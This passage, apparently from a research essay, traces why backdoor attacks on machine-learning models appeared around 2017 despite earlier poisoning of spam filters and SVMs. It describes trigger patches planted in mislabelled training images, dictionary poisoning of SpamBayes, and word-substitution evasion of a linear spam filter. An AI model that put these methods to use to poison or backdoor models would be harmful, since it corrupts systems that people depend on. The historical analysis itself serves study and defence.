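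It is more plausible to argue that early researchers could find a classical learner's weakness just by thinking about how it worked. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, for example, explain the success of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes by how often words appear in email. A few words make up much of ordinary email, and most other words are rare. A common word has a stable score because it appears in many training emails, but a handful of attack emails can change the score of a rare one. Any particular rare word is unlikely to turn up again soon, but a new message will probably contain several rare words. An attacker who poisons all the rare words will therefore affect most messages.

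A person can follow this reasoning by hand using the filter's formula, but could not have predicted in the same way which of a deep network's millions of weights would change. None of these researchers says that they chose spam filters because the filters were easy to analyse, so this explanation is also an inference, but it accounts for the attacks of 2006 to 2008 better than exact optimisation does.

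### A trigger needs no hard mathematics

Computational difficulty cannot explain why backdoor attacks came late. An attacker can add a trigger to mislabelled training examples without solving a bilevel optimization problem, and classical models can learn from such examples too.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) planted backdoors in linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, and two other linear classifiers. In one series of tests, the models learned to tell handwritten 7s from 1s using 1,500 training images. The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the bottom right corner of 10% of the images and mislabeled them. Models that were flexible enough learned the backdoor and stayed accurate on clean digits. The poisoned linear SVM developed large weights in that corner.

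Researchers in 2006 already had the mathematics and hardware this experiment needed. The group's tests on photographs are less relevant here because the classical models in those tests used features computed by AlexNet, a deep network from 2012.

The result has two limits. A classifier resisted the backdoor if its training strongly penalised large weights, a technique called regularisation. The linear models also needed a separate patch for each digit, because Cinà, Grosse and colleagues wanted triggered 7s to become 1s and triggered 1s to become 7s. In a linear model, a patch adds the same amount to the score of every image that carries it, so one patch can't raise the scores of one digit while lowering those of the other. An attacker who wants just one wrong answer, such as "1" for any image with the patch, needs only one patch.

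Theoretical work also supports this. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) illustrates backdoors with a spam filter. It shows that if a linear model has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data, a randomly chosen direction in the input space will, with high probability, be a suitable trigger.

Suppose a filter has learned from 100 emails described by 10,000 word features. The emails span at most 100 of the 10,000 dimensions, and on average at most 1% of the squared length of a random direction lies within them. The clean emails therefore barely constrain how the filter treats inputs shifted in that direction, so an attacker can choose. Not every problem leaves this much freedom, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* mentions a proof by Manoj and Blum that no backdoor exists for some natural learning problems.

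Researchers could also have thought of backdoors by 2011. A backdoor combines poisoned training data with an altered test input, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues wrote that year that an attacker can coordinate the two. Their survey describes no attack that teaches a model to respond to a trigger, but such an attack would clearly fit their description.

Deep networks learn backdoors more readily, and this is the part of the technical explanation that remains. Chen and colleagues said in 2017 that they focused on deep models, whose good performance they attributed to high capacity, meaning a large number of weights. *Backdoor Learning Curves* supports the link between capacity and backdoors. With 5% of the training images poisoned and ten passes through the data, the trigger succeeded 41.6% of the time in an 18-layer network and 72.0% in a 50-layer one. With 15% poisoned, the figures were 88.0%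 and 94.4%. This helps explain why backdoor research grew quickly once it had begun, but not why nobody had begun it with an SVM.

### Few deep networks to attack before 2012

Security researchers tend to study systems that people use, and before 2012 few people used deep networks. That year AlexNet, a deep network, won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs. In his keynote *Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security*, Biggio (2025) mentions this win alongside his own group's poisoning attack on SVMs, published the same year. SVMs were the standard classifier at the time, but deep networks soon replaced them for many tasks.

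Gu and colleagues also date the success of convolutional networks to the 2012 challenge. They open their 2017 paper with the "explosion" of deep learning over the previous five years and mention networks that drive cars and identify plants and animals. They cite these uses as reasons for concern but don't use them to explain why nobody had planted a backdoor earlier, so the adoption argument is partly inferred.

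Neural networks trained by backpropagation were in use long before 2012, for example to read handwritten amounts on cheques, so if researchers only needed a network in practical use, they could have attacked one in the 1990s. The best explanation for the delay is that the makers of a cheque reader could collect and label their own training images, which left outsiders no easy way to interfere. On this view, adoption mattered because it led developers of deep networks to use web photographs, public model collections and rented computers. This explanation is plausible, but it depends mostly on exposure and on how developers obtained their models, rather than on adoption itself.

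The timing also suggests that popularity was not enough to attract poisoning research. Deep networks became popular after 2012, and researchers began evasion attacks on them within about two years, but poisoning attacks took five.

Classical models also stayed popular. In 2021, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues still justified testing them by their broad use in industry, which they attributed to low computing requirements, good results and interpretable decisions. Deep networks gave researchers a new target without removing the old one, so their rise can explain why the backdoors of 2017 were in deep networks, but not why earlier researchers had overlooked SVMs.

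### Who trained the model

Gu and colleagues write that earlier work on poisoning typically assumed that the attacker influences a fixed share of the training data or sends inputs to a model that keeps learning. They consider this assumption sensible for models that are "relatively cheap to train and therefore unlikely to be outsourced". Deep networks, however, are expensive to train, so their owners often outsource the training.

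The supply-chain explanation is well supported, because researchers gave it in 2017 as their reason for departing from earlier threat models. The older literature confirms their description of those models. In 2011, Huang, Joseph and colleagues described an attack as a game in which the defender picks the learning algorithm and the attacker corrupts the training data, the test data or both. The defender always does the training in this game, so it doesn't cover a malicious trainer.

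SpamBayes users downloaded a program and trained it on their own mail, whereas someone building an image classifier in 2017 could download AlexNet or another network with trained weights. According to Gu and colleagues, adapting such a network often took just a few hours on a single graphics processor. That gave developers a strong reason to accept weights from strangers. Biggio and Roli describe backdoors as an attack on this practice.

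The explanation suits backdoors particularly well, because a hired trainer's model has to pass the customer's tests. Indiscriminate poisoning is mainly useful to an outsider who has access to the data but no other control over the model.

Chen and colleagues' attack is the best evidence that the supply chain is not the whole answer, because it would work even if nobody outsourced training or downloaded a model.

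An even earlier attack on deep learning, described by Gu and colleagues, also needed no malicious trainer. Shen and others studied collaborative learning, in which many users contribute data to a shared network. Someone who poisoned 10% of the data could make the network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues call this the closest work to their own, but point out that ordinary validation would expose the misclassifications. Outsourcing therefore gave researchers a new reason to think about backdoors, although backdoors don't technically require it.

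### Adversarial examples took the attention

From 2013, security research on deep networks concentrated on adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this research had "mainly focused" on them.

Evasion itself was older. Biggio illustrates it with a linear spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. The words "start", "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" give one message a total of 6, and anything above zero counts as spam. The spammer changes "start" to "st4rt" and "bang" to "b4ng", which removes 3 points because the filter has no weights for the new spellings. Adding "campus", a word typical of legitimate mail, removes another 4. The total is now −1, so the message gets through without any change to the filter's training data.

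In 2013 some researchers hoped that classifiers with curved, or non-linear, boundaries would prevent evasion. Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of files with a non-linear SVM, compared with 50% with a linear classifier. Biggio and Roli explain that the strategy suited linear classifiers but was too simple for non-linear ones. Later in 2013 Biggio's group used gradients to find more effective changes, and evaded both non-linear SVMs and neural networks.

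According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and others found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's output. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected to see different backgrounds or differently shaped objects. In one well-known example, a network recognised a school bus but classified a nearly identical picture as an ostrich.

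The surprise helped start a boom in research. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before their own. They argue that many authors wrongly dated the whole field from 2014 and rediscovered methods that security researchers already knew, such as designing an attack on a substitute model and using it against the real one. Biggio and Roli have a stake in this argument because some of the rediscovered methods were their own, but the publication dates support them.

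Publishing in different places may have helped separate the earlier work from research on deep learning. Much of the earlier work appeared at computer-security meetings such as AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, while Szegedy and others presented theirs at ICLR, a deep-learning conference. But the separation was far from complete. Biggio's group had published its SVM attack at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and NIPS, another leading conference in the field, had held a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007. The work of Gu and colleagues on backdoors in deep networks, at least, grew directly out of classical poisoning research. Their review of earlier attacks begins with spam filters and worm detectors, and they cite the 2011 survey for the idea of poisoning a training set.

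The attention argument also risks being circular, because saying that researchers neglected poisoning to study evasion doesn't explain why they preferred evasion. Biggio and Roli say that gradient-based poisoning takes much more computation than gradient-based evasion, so for indiscriminate attacks, tractability explains the preference. But a simple backdoor takes only one training run, so computation can't explain why researchers neglected backdoors. They may just have chosen evasion because its results were more surprising, but none of them gives this as a reason for their own choices.

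### Why no wave followed Geigel's paper

Geigel's Trojan avoided several of the supposed obstacles. He needed no bilevel optimisation to plant it, and he had already imagined a malicious supplier. His paper came out in 2013, a year after AlexNet's victory, but backdoor research did not take off then, which suggests that a workable idea and an interest in neural networks were not enough.

One possible reason is the attack's limited scope, which Jin and colleagues criticise. Researchers in 2013 may similarly have seen it as a way to hide malware rather than a general danger of machine learning. However, this applies a 2024 judgement to readers in 2013, none of whom has left an explanation.

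The paper was also easy for people working on learning algorithms to miss, because it appeared in a security journal just before interest in adversarial examples grew. In 2017 Biggio and Roli traced the history of poisoning from 2006 without mentioning it, though Liu and colleagues knew of it when they published their own Trojan that year.

The history favours explanations based on how people obtained and used their models. One group published a neural Trojan in 2013 and nobody followed, but in 2017 four groups published backdoors with different triggers and threat models. Some of these groups may have influenced each other, but so many attempts in one year suggest that circumstances had changed. By then deep networks were widely used, expensive to train and easy to download. A single missed paper can't prove this explanation, and an exciting demonstration with stop signs might have attracted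 followers in 2013 as well.

Indiscriminate poisoning takes less guesswork to explain. It began with spam filters and intrusion detectors because they were exposed to attackers, as researchers said from the start. The optimised attacks of the following decade mostly targeted small models because those were tractable, a reason Biggio and Roli confirmed in 2017. For backdoors, the best-documented reason is Gu and colleagues' point about outsourced training, followed by the spread of deep networks. Neither explains the absence of backdoor attacks on SVMs and spam filters, which were technically possible years earlier. The most likely explanation is that researchers studying those systems were thinking about spammers and intruders, whose obvious aims were to get past a detector or make it useless.
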